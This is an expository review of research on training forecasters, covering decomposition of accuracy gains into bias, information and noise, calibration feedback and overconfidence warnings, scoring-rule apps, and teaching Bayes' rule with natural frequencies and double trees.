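To divide an accuracy gain among the three, Satopää and colleagues change one quantity at a time from the control group's value to the trained group's and recalculate the expected score. The order of the changes affects the result. Suppose the control group knows nothing and its forecasts are so noisy that they are randomly 0 or 100 percent, which scores 0.5 when the base rate is 50 percent. The trained group is perfect and scores 0. If the control group gets full information first, its score doesn't change, because the noise still makes its forecasts random, so noise reduction is credited with the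 whole 0.5. If the noise is removed first, everyone forecasts 50 percent, which scores 0.25, so noise reduction and information are each credited with 0.25. The researchers average each quantity's credit over all possible orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. In this example, noise reduction gets 0.375 and information gets 0.125.

### What changed in the tournament

They applied the model to yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, and recoded the answers so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. The table shows results for forecasts in place 30 days before a question resolved. The last three columns give each component's contribution as a percentage of the first group's expected score.

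| Comparison | Brier scores (0 to 1) | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Untrained and trained teams | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Untrained individuals and untrained teams | 0.22, 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19, 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
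| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14, 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Among people who worked alone, almost nine tenths of the modelled gain from training came from reduced noise. Their estimated noise fell from 0.91 to 0.70, with a 95 percent interval of 0.13 to 0.29 for the difference. Information stayed at 0.34, and bias changed little, from 0.46 to 0.45. Teamwork and talent selection also reduced noise, but about half of their benefit came from less bias and more information.

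The benefit of training shrank as the resolution date approached. In the comparison of trained and untrained teams, noise reduction was the largest part of the benefit throughout the last 60 days, but it was larger in the first half of that period. Bias reduction also contributed more when resolution was further away, while the contribution of information hardly changed. For teamwork, noise reduction made up almost half of the benefit at every stage, and the contribution of information grew towards the end, perhaps because team members shared incoming news.

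Superforecasters had less noise and less bias than ordinary trained teams 60 days before a question resolved, but about 10 days before resolution they became slightly more biased. Their average forecasts had fallen below the base rate of change. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were forecasting 0 percent to gain tiny advantages on the leaderboard, at the risk of a heavy penalty if the unexpected happened.

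The course reduced bias surprisingly little, given that its first principle was to look up base rates. Change happened on about 19 percent of these questions. Judging by the fitted values, people working alone gave it an average probability of about 38 percent if untrained and 37 percent if trained, both about twice the actual rate. Someone who said 19 percent every time would have scored about 0.15, better than either group, though nobody could have known the exact figure beforehand.

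These results depend on the model. If it fitted the trained group better than the control group, some of the misfit could look like extra noise in the control group. The researchers tested the method on simulated data, including data that broke its assumptions, and it recovered the true values reasonably well. In a small experiment where people predicted the moves of game-playing bots, the estimates also reflected whether the researchers had added information, random errors or one-sided errors. The method does not always attribute improvement to noise reduction. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied it to language models trained with several different reward formulas. The version rewarded by Brier score gained the most information, and little of its improvement came from noise reduction. Two other versions became noisier.

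### Why a course about bias would reduce noise

Starting from a base rate makes forecasts more consistent, even when it doesn't make them right on average. Without training, people estimating the risk of a coup might say 3 percent if they have read nothing about it, or 40 percent if they have just read an alarming article. If they all count past coups first, their estimates will start closer together, though the whole group may still be too high if the reference class is unsuitable. Satopää and colleagues point out that finding a good reference class takes skill and effort, while avoiding extreme forecasts is comparatively easy.

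They also suggest that training helped people turn vague hunches into numbers. A 95 percent forecast implies odds of 19 to 1, and a 90 percent forecast only 9 to 1. Someone who understands the difference is less likely to choose between them arbitrarily. The researchers admit that these explanations are easy to come up with in hindsight, since earlier papers from the project had credited training with reducing bias.

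The model's definition of "bias" explains part of the puzzle. It covers only a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate the chance of change. Overconfidence, which most psychologists would call a bias, counts as noise because it pushes some forecasts too high and others too low. Even a person who consistently exaggerated every judgment by the same factor would be classed as noisy. The course warned against overconfidence, so any resulting drop in overconfidence would be counted as a reduction in noise.

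Moore and colleagues found such a success in 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over the first three years. Confidence here means the probability a person gave to the answer they thought most likely.

| Group | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Trained individuals | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Untrained teams | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
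| Trained teams | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training halved overconfidence among people working alone, more by lowering their confidence than by making them right more often. The difference between trained and untrained teams was similar in size but not statistically significant. The effect lasted all year, although regular feedback on scores may have helped sustain it.

Even untrained forecasters were only slightly overconfident by the standards of earlier research, which found an average gap of about 9 points between confidence and accuracy. The serious errors came when forecasters claimed complete certainty, which they did in 7.8 percent of their forecasts. They were right in only 84 percent of those cases, whereas forecasts made with 95 percent confidence came true 90 percent of the time. Certainty was least justified early in the period when a question was open.

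Lower average confidence can explain only a little of the gain in accuracy. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, an average gap of 4.3 points adds about 0.002 to the score, while probability training improved scores by about 0.02 in year 1. Larger gaps at particular confidence levels would add more, but much of the improvement probably came from forecasters getting better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Chang and colleagues state that training improved both calibration and resolution.

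### Which principles the trained forecasters used

In year 4, the project tried to find out which parts of the course mattered. When trained forecasters explained a forecast, they could tick boxes for the CHAMPS KNOW principles they had used. They submitted 6,714 explanations and ticked at least one box in 69 percent of them. Chang and colleagues then compared the standardised scores of these forecasts, where lower scores are better.

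| Principle ticked | Explanations | Mean standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Selecting the right level of effort | 330 | 0.26 |
| Power players and their preferences | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| No box ticked | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Hunting for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Wildcards | 400 | 0.40 |
| Adjusting and updating | 1,239 | 0.44 |
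| Norms and protocols of institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |

When the researchers analysed all ten principles together, only comparison classes were associated with significantly better scores. Post-mortems and other perspectives were associated with significantly worse ones. When the researchers excluded forecasts citing those two, the remaining probability principles were associated with better accuracy (p < 0.001), but the remaining political principles were not (p = 0.78).

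This supports the idea that base rates are the useful part of the course, but a correlation between the boxes people ticked and their accuracy doesn't establish cause. For example, people usually conduct a post-mortem after a forecast has gone badly, so the poor score probably led to the post-mortem rather than the reverse. People who look for comparison classes may be more comfortable with numbers, and numeracy predicted accuracy in every year of the tournament. They may also use base rates mainly on questions where good records exist and they already know where to find them.

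A tick records what someone said about their reasoning, but they may have already settled on a number by other means. As a group, forecasts with at least one tick scored slightly worse (0.42) than those with none (0.37). The analysis also treated every explanation as independent, though many came from the same people, which makes the p-values too small. Chang and colleagues caution against concluding that the other principles did nothing. They recommend trials that teach different principles to randomly chosen groups, which would show which principles help.

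### Practice and updating

Training might also work by getting people to return to a question more often. Trained forecasters made slightly fewer forecasts in total than untrained ones but more per question (an average of 1.58 against 1.35 in year 1). Chang and colleagues call this "targeted practice" and tested whether it accounted for some of the benefit of training. For this test, known as mediation analysis, to succeed, training must increase the number of forecasts per question, and more forecasts per question must go with better scores.

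| Year | Forecasts per question, untrained and trained | Evidence that practice carried part of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35, 1.58 | Clear (p = 0.01) |
| 2 | 1.47, 1.56 | None; training did not significantly increase practice |
| 3 | 1.90, 4.27 | Borderline (p = 0.05) |
| 4 | 2.53, 3.11 | None; neither link was significant |

According to the paper's discussion section, the data supported this pathway in three of the four years, but the reported results support it clearly in one year and weakly in another. The indirect effect on standardised score in year 1 was 0.02, about a sixth of the gap between probability-trained and untrained forecasters.

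The benefit of "practice" may come from updating, since returning to a question replaces an old forecast with one based on newer evidence. This fits the other results better than the explanation that people were getting better at forecasting. Experience in an earlier season brought no significant gain in accuracy by itself, and Moore and colleagues found that people in their third season were no better calibrated than people in their first.

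*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined how 515 people revised their forecasts. All had worked alone over the four years and had revised forecasts on at least ten questions. On average, they made two forecasts per question, and each revision changed the forecast by 20 percentage points. The researchers divided them at the median into frequent and infrequent updaters, and again into those who made small and large changes. To avoid judging people on the forecasts used to classify them, the researchers measured updating habits on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other.

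Forecasters who made frequent, small changes scored 0.292 on the 0-to-2 scale, compared with 0.432 for those who made large, infrequent ones. Resolution accounted for 0.119 of that difference and calibration for only 0.021. People who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate.

Changing a forecast in small steps and changing it often seem to reflect different strengths. People who made small changes had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct later. Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no better than anyone else's, but their final forecasts were much better. They also logged in more often and followed more links to news stories.

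Trained forecasters made updates that were about 12 percent smaller than those of untrained forecasters (p = 0.012). They also updated about 15 percent more often, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.075). In separate mediation analyses, smaller updates accounted for 29 percent of the effect of training on accuracy (95 percent interval 9 to 55 percent). More frequent updating accounted for 17 percent, but its interval included zero.

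The project randomly assigned training but not updating habits. Someone who understood a question well might make small changes and score well simply because of that understanding. The sample also included only people who had revised forecasts on at least ten questions. Since training may affect who meets that condition, the trained and untrained people in the sample may differ in ways besides training.

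Atanasov and colleagues think base rates are the most likely link between training and smaller changes. A forecaster who starts from a stable historical frequency gives less weight to each new headline, and the people who made small changes stood out for their good first forecasts. This explanation also fits the finding that training reduces noise. If forecasters react only to relevant news, the squared changes in their probabilities, added up until the outcome is known, should on average equal p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. The total was well above this value for people who made large changes and close to it for those who made small ones.

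The course never told people to make small changes, and such advice would probably have made their forecasts worse. When the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts with each change reduced by 30 percent, scores became about 4 percent worse. Making the changes 20 to 30 percent larger improved scores by only 0.3 percent.

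## Calibration training: feedback and warnings about overconfidence

Calibration training is older than the tournament course and deals almost entirely with overconfidence, which was one of several topics in the course. Psychologists developed the training mainly with general-knowledge questions, because people can see how well they did within minutes instead of waiting months for an election or a missile test.

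### Answer, see the results, answer again

People first answer a long list of questions, such as whether the Suez Canal is longer than the Panama Canal, and state how likely each answer is to be right. When a question has two possible answers, this probability should never be below 50 percent, because anyone who thinks their answer is probably wrong should choose the other one. The trainer then groups the answers by stated probability and plots a calibration curve, which shows how often the person was right at each level. Someone who was right on only 75 percent of the answers they rated at 90 percent can see that they were overconfident and try to correct this on the next list. Trainers could use the same kind of curve to show people how reliable an AI's forecasts have been.

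The lists need to be long because each point on the curve depends on only some of the answers. If 200 answers are spread evenly over six levels of confidence, each level has about 33. If a person's true success rate at one level is 70 percent, the observed rate would typically differ from it by about 8 points by chance.

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each. After each session, an experimenter spent five to ten minutes going over the trainee's calibration curve and scores with them. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement followed the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern. About a third of the participants were well calibrated before any training. The improvement transferred modestly to several related kinds of probability judgment that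 participants had not practised, and not at all to two others.

In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) applied the method to real forecasts. Participants predicted 55 football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Calibration feedback improved performance, again in a single step, this time between the second and third sessions. Learning only the results had very little effect. A forecaster can't tell from one lost game whether 70 percent was too high, and few people keep a running count of how their 70 percent forecasts turn out.

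People also seem to need more than an explanation of good calibration to become better calibrated. In *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1981), 71 people answered 200 questions. About half the people first read a three-page explanation of calibration, which compared a good judge to an accurate thermometer and gave the results of two imaginary people, one perfectly calibrated and one not. Reading this made no difference to their calibration. Across all 71 people, average overconfidence was about 10 percentage points, and only six were reasonably well calibrated.

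### Feedback on confidence and lessons about the subject

Feedback about a person's confidence contains no information about the subject being judged, so it should improve calibration without changing resolution. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, tested this with 84 psychology students who knew little about art. The students looked at 100 slides of artworks and gave the probability that each came from the later of two named periods. After a 45-minute break for training, they judged 100 more.

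The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. In one group, each student saw their calibration curve and discussed it for two to five minutes with an experimenter, who stressed the danger of extreme probabilities. A second group heard a half-hour lecture on the four periods of art and practised on 20 slides. The control group did an unrelated task. Half of the slides were hard, judging by how an earlier group of students had done on them.

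| Group | Slides | Overconfidence before and after (points) | Resolution before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | Hard | 18.8, 10.6 | 0.048, 0.039 |
| Calibration feedback | Easy | 4.2, −2.2 | 0.106, 0.116 |
| Art lecture | Hard | 17.6, 18.4 | 0.054, 0.092 |
| Art lecture | Easy | 4.1, 11.2 | 0.109, 0.141 |
| Control | Hard | 18.8, 16.8 | 0.055, 0.056 |
| Control | Easy | 4.9, 2.3 | 0.112, 0.135 |

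Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence but did not significantly change resolution. After the feedback, students rarely answered 0 or 100 percent and kept most of their probabilities between 30 and 70 percent. The lecture raised resolution on the hard slides, where the share of correct answers rose from 57 to 71 percent. It also made students much more overconfident on the easy slides, because they had learned something about art but overestimated how much.

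Overconfidence on the easy slides fell in both the feedback group and the control group. It fell more in the feedback group, but the difference was not significant. On the hard slides, the lecture improved Brier scores significantly more than the unrelated task did, but calibration feedback did not. With only 25 to 30 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

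Telling people how good their resolution is does not seem to raise it either. Benson and Önkal gave this feedback to some of their football forecasters, and it worked no better than giving them the results. A forecaster who learns that their resolution is poor still doesn't know which team will win. The effects of the two kinds of training can overlap, though. In a stock-price experiment by Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995), people who received an overall accuracy score and detailed calibration feedback improved in both forecasting skill and calibration.

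### A two-minute warning for national security officials

A warning based on other people's mistakes is much easier to give than personal feedback, which requires a test, a scorer and a second test. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tried such a warning on 1,894 officials who studied at four military colleges in North America and Europe between 2015 and 2023. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and almost three quarters were serving members of the armed forces. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, which produced 63,130 judgments in total.

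The officials were far more overconfident than the tournament's forecasters. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, and when they claimed complete certainty they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280 on the 0-to-1 scale, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50 percent to everything. They had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence worsened their scores more than this knowledge improved them. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of them would have scored better by making every judgment with less certainty.

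Friedman randomly chose some officials to read a short text at the start of the survey. It showed the calibration curve of earlier participants and explained that they had been systematically overconfident and that almost all of them would have done better with less certainty. Officials took two minutes on average to read it.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 689 | 643 |
| Mean Brier score (0 to 1) | 0.274 | 0.291 |
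| Average confidence in the favoured side | 73% | 78% |

The difference in scores is about 6 percent, or a quarter of a standard deviation. In a mediation analysis, greater caution accounts for 91 percent of the difference, with a 95 percent interval of 65 to 148 percent.

Two minutes of reading produced about the same percentage improvement as the Good Judgment Project's course did in its third and fourth years. But the officials were much more overconfident to begin with. Untrained tournament forecasters who worked alone were overconfident by only about 4 points, so a warning could have done little for them, and most of their improvement must have come from something other than reducing overconfidence.

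Even the officials who read the warning scored worse than 0.250. They still gave the side they favoured an average chance of 73 percent. They answered the survey immediately after reading the warning and weren't tested again, so the trial can't show whether the effect lasted. Only about 2,500 of the judgments in the whole study were forecasts, and the rest concerned present facts. Overconfidence was greater on the forecasts, which suggests that caution might help at least as much there, although Friedman notes that the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty.

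General caution can't remove all of the officials' error. Friedman gave some of them a statement, for example that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and gave others the reverse. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to about 100 percent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110 percent, so people tended to believe whichever version they read. Moving every probability towards 50 percent reduces the harm this tendency does to accuracy but doesn't correct the tendency itself. Friedman recommends estimating the chances of several competing possibilities instead of asking whether a single one is true.

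Surprisingly, this warning worked when Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's three pages did not. Their text described a badly calibrated character who was underconfident on some answers and overconfident on others, so readers had no particular reason to lower their own figures. Friedman's warning gave the officials a direction in which to adjust theirs. If that explains the difference, the officials may have improved by following an instruction, without becoming better at judging how much they knew.

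### When lower confidence helps and when it hurts

Whether such an instruction helps depends on people's initial calibration. On the 0-to-1 scale, the average score is again (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the stated probability and q is the proportion of events that happen. The table applies this formula to the officials' 90 percent judgments and to an imaginary underconfident group.

| Stated probability | How often it happens | Average score |
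|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 0.354 |
| 75% | 57% | 0.278 |
| 57% | 57% | 0.245 |
| 70% | 90% | 0.13 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.18 |

If the officials lowered their confidence from 90 to 75 percent, they would move less than halfway to the correct figure of 57 percent but get about 70 percent of the possible improvement in their score. Because errors are squared, the first few points removed from a large error improve the score the most. Even a perfect correction to 57 percent would only bring the score to 0.245, hardly better than the 0.250 for saying 50 percent. To do much better, the officials would need to know more about which statements were true.

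The second group is underconfident. Events to which it gives a 70 percent chance happen 90 percent of the time. If a trainer persuades its members to say 60 percent instead, their score worsens from 0.13 to 0.18. Saying 90 percent would have improved it to 0.09.

In general, lowering a probability by an amount d changes the average score by

d² − 2d(p − q)

Lowering confidence by d improves the score only if d is less than twice the overconfidence, p − q. Someone who is 33 points too high would gain from any reduction smaller than 66 points, but people who are nearly calibrated have little room for error. The tournament's untrained individuals were overconfident by 4.3 points on average. If that gap were uniform, lowering their confidence by 5 points would improve the score by about 0.002, and lowering it by 10 would make it slightly worse. Trained teams were overconfident by only 0.7 points,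 so even a 5-point reduction would worsen their score.

This makes general advice risky. Friedman suggests that officials who think something is likely should consider its chances closer to 60 percent than to 90. That is sensible for the people in the study. But in the tournament, outcomes that forecasters put at 95 percent happened about 85 percent of the time according to the figures Friedman cites, and 90 percent according to Moore and colleagues. Even using the lower figure, changing those forecasts to 60 percent would have worsened their average score from about 0.14 to 0.19. An organisation that has kept its forecasters' records can check whether they are overconfident or underconfident. A statistician can then use a formula to correct people's probabilities, or an AI's, without training anyone.

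### Analysts who were already too cautious

Some professionals are too cautious. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of a Canadian government intelligence secretariat and found them systematically underconfident. These forecasts came from the analysts' actual work, whereas Friedman's officials were answering a quick survey. Analysts whose names are attached to a report may prefer "likely" to "almost certain" because it is easier to defend afterwards. Mandel and Barnes found that underconfidence was greatest where analysts were likely to face the most pressure to answer for their judgments. Friedman suggests that an organisation's procedures may reduce its members' natural overconfidence and even overcorrect it.

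A course against overconfidence could therefore harm the very people whom intelligence agencies would send on it. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested one at the request of a Canadian intelligence organisation that had already been using it. The course, which the company Hubbard Decision Research sells, consists of six videos with repeated tests and feedback, and takes three to four hours. It teaches two main techniques:

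- In the equivalent bet, people imagine winning $1,000 if their answer is right, or else spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. If they would rather spin the wheel, their confidence is too high and they should lower it. If they would rather bet on the answer, they should raise it.
- In the premortem, they assume that their answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and adjust the estimate.

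Seventy Canadian analysts took one test about a week before the course and another after it, usually the next day. Both tests had 20 true-or-false statements, each comparing the populations of two cities. On 20 more questions, the analysts gave a range meant to have a 90 percent chance of containing a city's population.

The analysts' ranges were much too narrow before the course. Afterwards the ranges were better calibrated, a large effect of more than one standard deviation. On the true-or-false statements, the analysts were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. Their share of correct answers fell from 80 to 76 percent, a difference just short of statistical significance. Because underconfidence grew even though accuracy fell, average confidence must have fallen by more than 4 percentage points.

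Averaged over both tasks, overconfidence dropped from 21 points to 1. The 1-point average mostly reflects overconfidence and underconfidence cancelling out. When Kelly and Mandel ignored the direction of each analyst's error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after training was still 19 points. Friedman cites their study as showing that the course significantly improved accuracy, which overstates the result.

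If the analysts had become better at judging how much they knew, their confidence should have risen where it was too low. The people who improved most on one task should also have tended to improve on the other, but they did not. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence generally, and they think its content encouraged this. Its tables listed two degrees of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence, and the premortem asks people for reasons to doubt an answer even if they already doubt it too much.

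The study had no control group, so some of the change might have appeared on a second test even without the training. Kelly and Mandel had matched the two sets of questions for difficulty or familiarity in an earlier experiment, which makes it less likely that differences between the sets caused the change. Practice alone would also have to explain why the analysts' calibration got worse on one task and better on the other.

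### Apps and automated feedback

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees had an experimenter to talk to. An app would be much cheaper, provided it can do the same job, but it needs a way to score each answer. A proper scoring rule rewards people for reporting the probabilities they actually believe. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) argues that people who are practising need other things from a score as well, and proposes the Practical scoring rule, a modified logarithmic score meant to be more intuitive for learners.

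Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, ran two experiments with 610 and 871 people, far more than the earlier laboratory studies. Participants chose the more populous of two cities and stated their confidence. One group received no feedback, and another learned whether each answer was right and their percentage correct in each block of questions. A third group also received a Practical score for each answer and, at the end of each block, a statement of how over- or underconfident they had been. Neither form of feedback improved calibration. People who scored higher on a test of actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, were better calibrated overall but didn't improve more with practice.

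A smaller study had a more encouraging result. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), 153 business students made 52 forecasts of American college football games over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the app's training took less than half an hour, modestly reduced overconfidence, and improved calibration and accuracy. This study has an advantage over the city quizzes because the students forecast real events over a much longer period than a laboratory session. However, the researchers describe it as exploratory, and the result comes from an analysis that matched students with similar characteristics.

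Martin and Mandel's null result deserves more weight because their samples were large and they used control groups, but it doesn't show that every app will fail. Earlier successes usually involved intensive sessions with an experienced trainer, and being told by a trainer to "stop using 100 percent" may help people in a way that seeing a score on a screen does not.

### A skill or a shift

Most of this evidence suggests that calibration training changes people's general level of confidence but does little to help them tell a safe answer from a doubtful one. People improve in one step, as they would if they had taken a simple piece of advice, and extra practice adds little. The most direct evidence comes from *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). Lichtenstein and Fischhoff called back 15 of their trainees with usable results and compared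 them with 12 untrained people and eight experts on calibration, including themselves. Everyone answered 500 questions about populations, distances and historical dates.

| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (1 is ideal) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

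The last row shows how sensitive people's confidence was to difficulty, which should change if their judgment really improves. The researchers classed half of the questions as easy and half as hard, based on how far apart the two populations, distances or dates were. They then divided the rise in a person's confidence from hard to easy questions by the rise in their accuracy. At a value of 0.30, confidence rises by only 3 points when accuracy rises by 10. The trained group was no more sensitive to difficulty than the untrained group.

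Because of this insensitivity, good calibration depends partly on how hard the test happens to be. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so for each person there is some level of difficulty at which the errors cancel out. For the untrained group, that level was a test on which they would get about 78 percent right, and for the trained group, about 63 percent. The trainees had got 67 percent right on their practice questions, and the new test happened to be about as hard. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff acknowledge that this may be the only reason the trained group looked better calibrated. Kelly and Mandel's analysts got about 80 percent of the true-or-false statements right, which may be why they were underconfident on them before the course.

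The experts had read the research on overconfidence, and every one of them was underconfident, apparently because they were trying so hard to avoid overconfidence. They were more sensitive to difficulty than the other groups, although we can't tell from the study whether their expertise was the cause.

The same study provides almost the only long-term evidence on whether the shift from calibration feedback lasts. Sixteen trainees agreed to return. Ten had finished three sessions of training between three and six months earlier, and six had finished 11 sessions a year earlier. As a group they were still less confident than the untrained people, claiming certainty in 9.6 percent of their answers, compared with 22.4 percent. But people were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The trainees had come through personal contacts and the untrained people through a job listing, and a third of the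 original trainees had been well calibrated before training. The researchers also reminded the trainees to be as well calibrated as possible. In the Good Judgment Project, lower overconfidence lasted through each season, but forecasters could reread the lesson and saw their scores regularly.

It may be hard to teach people to do more than raise or lower their confidence across all questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff point out that people don't perceive the difficulty of a question separately from their own uncertainty about it. A question seems easy to them when they feel sure of the answer, and sometimes that answer is wrong.

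## Teaching Bayes' rule and teaching people to spot biases: what lasts and what transfers

People who lower all their probabilities after a calibration course haven't learned how to reason about any particular question. Other courses try to teach that reasoning. Some teach Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and others teach people to notice common mistakes in their own judgment. Both can produce large gains, but researchers mostly measure them on problems like those in the lesson.

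### Bayes' rule in percentages and in counts

Suppose a country has a 2 percent chance of a coup in any given year. A warning system raises a flag in 80 percent of the years that have a coup and in 10 percent of the years that don't. This year it raises one. Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

P(coup | flag) = P(flag | coup) × P(coup) / [P(flag | coup) × P(coup) + P(flag | no coup) × P(no coup)]

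where the vertical bar means "given". With these figures, the calculation is

0.80 × 0.02 / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.114 = 0.14

The same problem is easier to solve with counts. Of 1,000 country-years, 20 have a coup, and the system flags 16 of those and 98 of the other 980. So 16 of the 114 flags are correct, and a flagged country-year has a 14 percent chance of a coup. Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies. They show why the chance is so low. Quiet years are so common that even a 10 percent false-alarm rate produces about six times as many false flags as true ones.

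Forecasters with several pieces of evidence may prefer odds. The odds of a coup start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag is eight times as likely in a coup year as in a quiet one, so the odds rise to 8 to 49, which is again a probability of 14 percent.

Few people can solve such a problem without help. *How to teach Bayesian reasoning* (Steib, Büchter and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which about 5 percent of people answered correctly when the problem gave percentages, and about 25 percent when it gave counts. A common mistake is to answer 80 percent, which confuses the chance of a flag in a coup year with the chance of a coup after a flag. Some people subtract the false-alarm rate from 80 percent and answer 70 percent, and others repeat the base rate of 2 percent as if there had been no flag. Professionals make these mistakes too. HIV counsellors have treated a positive test as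 proof of infection when the true probability was about 70 percent.

Confusing the two probabilities would hurt a forecaster's score far more than applying Bayes' rule would help it. Suppose three forecasters cover all 1,000 country-years and are scored on the 0-to-1 Brier scale, where lower is better. The first ignores the warning system, always says 2 percent and scores 0.020. The second applies Bayes' rule, saying 14 percent after a flag and 0.5 percent otherwise, and scores 0.018, an improvement of about a tenth. The third says 80 percent after a flag and 0.5 percent otherwise, and scores 0.067, more than three times the score from ignoring the system.

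### Lessons that last for weeks

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) wrote a computer tutorial that taught people to turn percentages into counts, and compared it with a version that taught them to put the percentages into the formula for Bayes' rule. Both groups could apply what they had learned to new problems, but the group taught to use counts improved more at first and kept more of the improvement when the researchers retested them weeks later.

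Ruscio (2003), in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, taught 113 students to solve a problem about mammograms using Bayes' formula or one of three layouts (a two-by-two table, a grid or a tree). All the groups did equally well on new problems straight after the lesson. Four weeks later, the students who had learned the formula solved fewer problems than the others.

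Steib and colleagues ran a larger comparison, in which they randomly assigned 515 German law and medical students to one of four computer courses lasting about half an hour, or to no course. The students took one test beforehand, another on the same day and a third about eight weeks later. Each problem gave a base rate, a hit rate and a false-alarm rate as percentages, with no diagram, and students had to come within half a percentage point of the right answer. The table shows the estimated share of correct answers for a student with average school grades in mathematics.

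| Course | Before | Same day | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double tree with counts | 15% | 72% | 57% |
| Probability tree, as taught in schools | 15% | 58% | 38% |
| Counts without a diagram | 15% | 56% | 34% |
| Unit square with counts | 15% | 54% | 33% |
| No course | 15% | 26% | 25% |

Students who took no course still improved by 11 points the same day, perhaps because the second test repeated some problems from the first. Students who learned the double tree were ahead of this group by 46 points that day and by 32 points eight weeks later. Students who took one of the other three courses were ahead by about 30 points that day, but by only 8 to 13 points eight weeks later.

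A double tree for the coup example starts with 1,000 country-years and divides them into 20 with a coup and 980 without. It then divides the 20 into 16 flagged and 4 unflagged, and the 980 into 98 flagged and 882 unflagged. Finally, the branches rejoin to give totals of 114 flagged and 886 unflagged country-years. The double tree may have worked better because an ordinary tree stops at the four groups, so the student has to realise that the two flagged ones need adding up.

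Remembering a diagram did not guarantee a correct answer. Among people taught the probability tree, 86 percent drew it on the day of training and 78 percent still drew it eight weeks later, but the group's share of correct answers fell by about 20 points. The unit square, which represents each group in a problem as an area within a square, was harder to remember, and only 22 percent of the people taught it still drew it after eight weeks. It is also awkward for rare events, because a 2 percent risk of a coup would be a strip one fiftieth of the square's width.

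The course on counts without a diagram did no better than the school course on the probability tree, which uses no counts. This complicates Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's conclusion. Steib and colleagues suggest that the school course may have benefited from its diagram or from the experienced teachers who helped design it. Students with better mathematics grades generally gained more from the courses, but on the day of the lesson the double tree helped weaker and stronger students about equally.

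The later tests each included one problem from the other group's field, such as a Covid antibody test for the law students. Students did about as well on it as on problems from their own field, so they had learned a method that worked for more than one subject, although every problem supplied the same three kinds of input.

### Longer courses in statistics

A statistics course provides much more practice, and more varied examples, than half an hour at a computer. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) tested whether students on an introductory course would use statistics without being prompted. They telephoned some students early in the term and others late, for what appeared to be a survey of opinions about sport. One question was why a player who has an outstanding first season usually does worse in the second. Part of the answer is that an outstanding season usually involves some good luck, which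 is unlikely to be repeated. Students called late in the term gave statistical answers more often on some of the questions.

This is good evidence of transfer, because the students didn't know that anyone was testing them on the course. But all of them were taking it, so the comparison can't separate the course's effect from the effect of anything else they learned that term.

In a later experiment, Fong and Nisbett (1991) taught people that large samples are more reliable than small ones, using examples from either sport or ability testing. Immediately afterwards, people reasoned equally well about both subjects. Two weeks later they had lost some of the benefit in the subject they had not practised, but still did better than untrained people. An immediate test can therefore exaggerate how well training transfers as well as how long it lasts.

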